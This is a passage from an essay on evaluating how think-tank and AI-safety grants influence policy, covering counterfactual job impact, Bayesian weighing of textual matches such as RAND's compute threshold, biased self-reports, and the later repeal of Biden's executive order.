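Think tanks have also tried to measure one another. *Measuring Think Tank Performance* (Clark 2013) finds limits in counting things, assessing work qualitatively and asking experts to rank organizations. Its own index measures public profile. The paper's publisher, the Center for Global Development, is itself a think tank and so had an interest in how think tanks are measured. A public profile can help an organization reach officials, but CSET's and RAND's most important work may have taken place in private meetings, which such an index would miss.

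### Where judgments go wrong

Jobs are easy to verify, but counting them doesn't show how much the funding changed. Berger reports that over 80 percent of the alumni of MATS, a research training program that Open Philanthropy first backed with $250,000 in 2019, now work full-time in AI safety and security. But MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and many of those it picks would probably have entered the field anyway. Government jobs raise the same problem. If Khan hadn't taken his job at the NSC, someone else would have, so his influence was the difference between what he did there and what that person would have done. Two grantees can also count the same career, as Horizon and RAND could with a Horizon fellow at RAND.

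Matching text is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. RAND's Jeff Alstott suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the executive order used that number six weeks later. Suppose an evaluator initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that RAND had supplied the figure, which is odds of 1 to 4. A match was almost certain if RAND supplied it, but might still have had a 50 percent chance if RAND didn't, because Alstott could have heard the figure from officials or taken it from the same source they used. The match therefore doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or a 33 percent chance that RAND supplied the figure.

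These numbers are also hypothetical, but the method is a standard application of Bayes' rule. Collier's addendum recommends Bayesian tools because they measure the strength of evidence on a continuous scale. An unusual error in both documents would be much better evidence than a shared round number, since two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Differences between the documents also count, because an evaluator who lists only the passages where a law resembles a think tank's proposal will find influence almost everywhere.

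The people who know most about a decision often have a stake in how others see it. Grantees want credit when they are raising money, but may want less of it when a senator starts asking questions. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* essay notes that many groups claim to have been decisive in passing the same law. RAND's spokesperson, on the other hand, described a smaller role for RAND in the executive order than Politico did. Critics can exaggerate too, because secret control of policy makes a better story than a think tank's help with some details.

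Evaluators who stop when a government adopts a policy will miss what happens to it later. The same essay cites the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which seemed momentous at the time but was gradually undone over the following years. The essay recommends asking whether advocates have a plausible plan to protect what they won.

Biden's executive order lasted just under 15 months before Trump revoked it. Suppose the policy in the earlier example would have been worth $5 billion, spread evenly over ten years, but a new president repealed it after 15 months. It would have delivered only an eighth of its value, or $625 million. An 8 percent chance of having caused that is worth $50 million, less than half of what the grants cost. The calculation would change if part of the policy survived, as government testing of AI models did after Biden's order ended, or if the policy provoked opponents who then blocked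 other laws.
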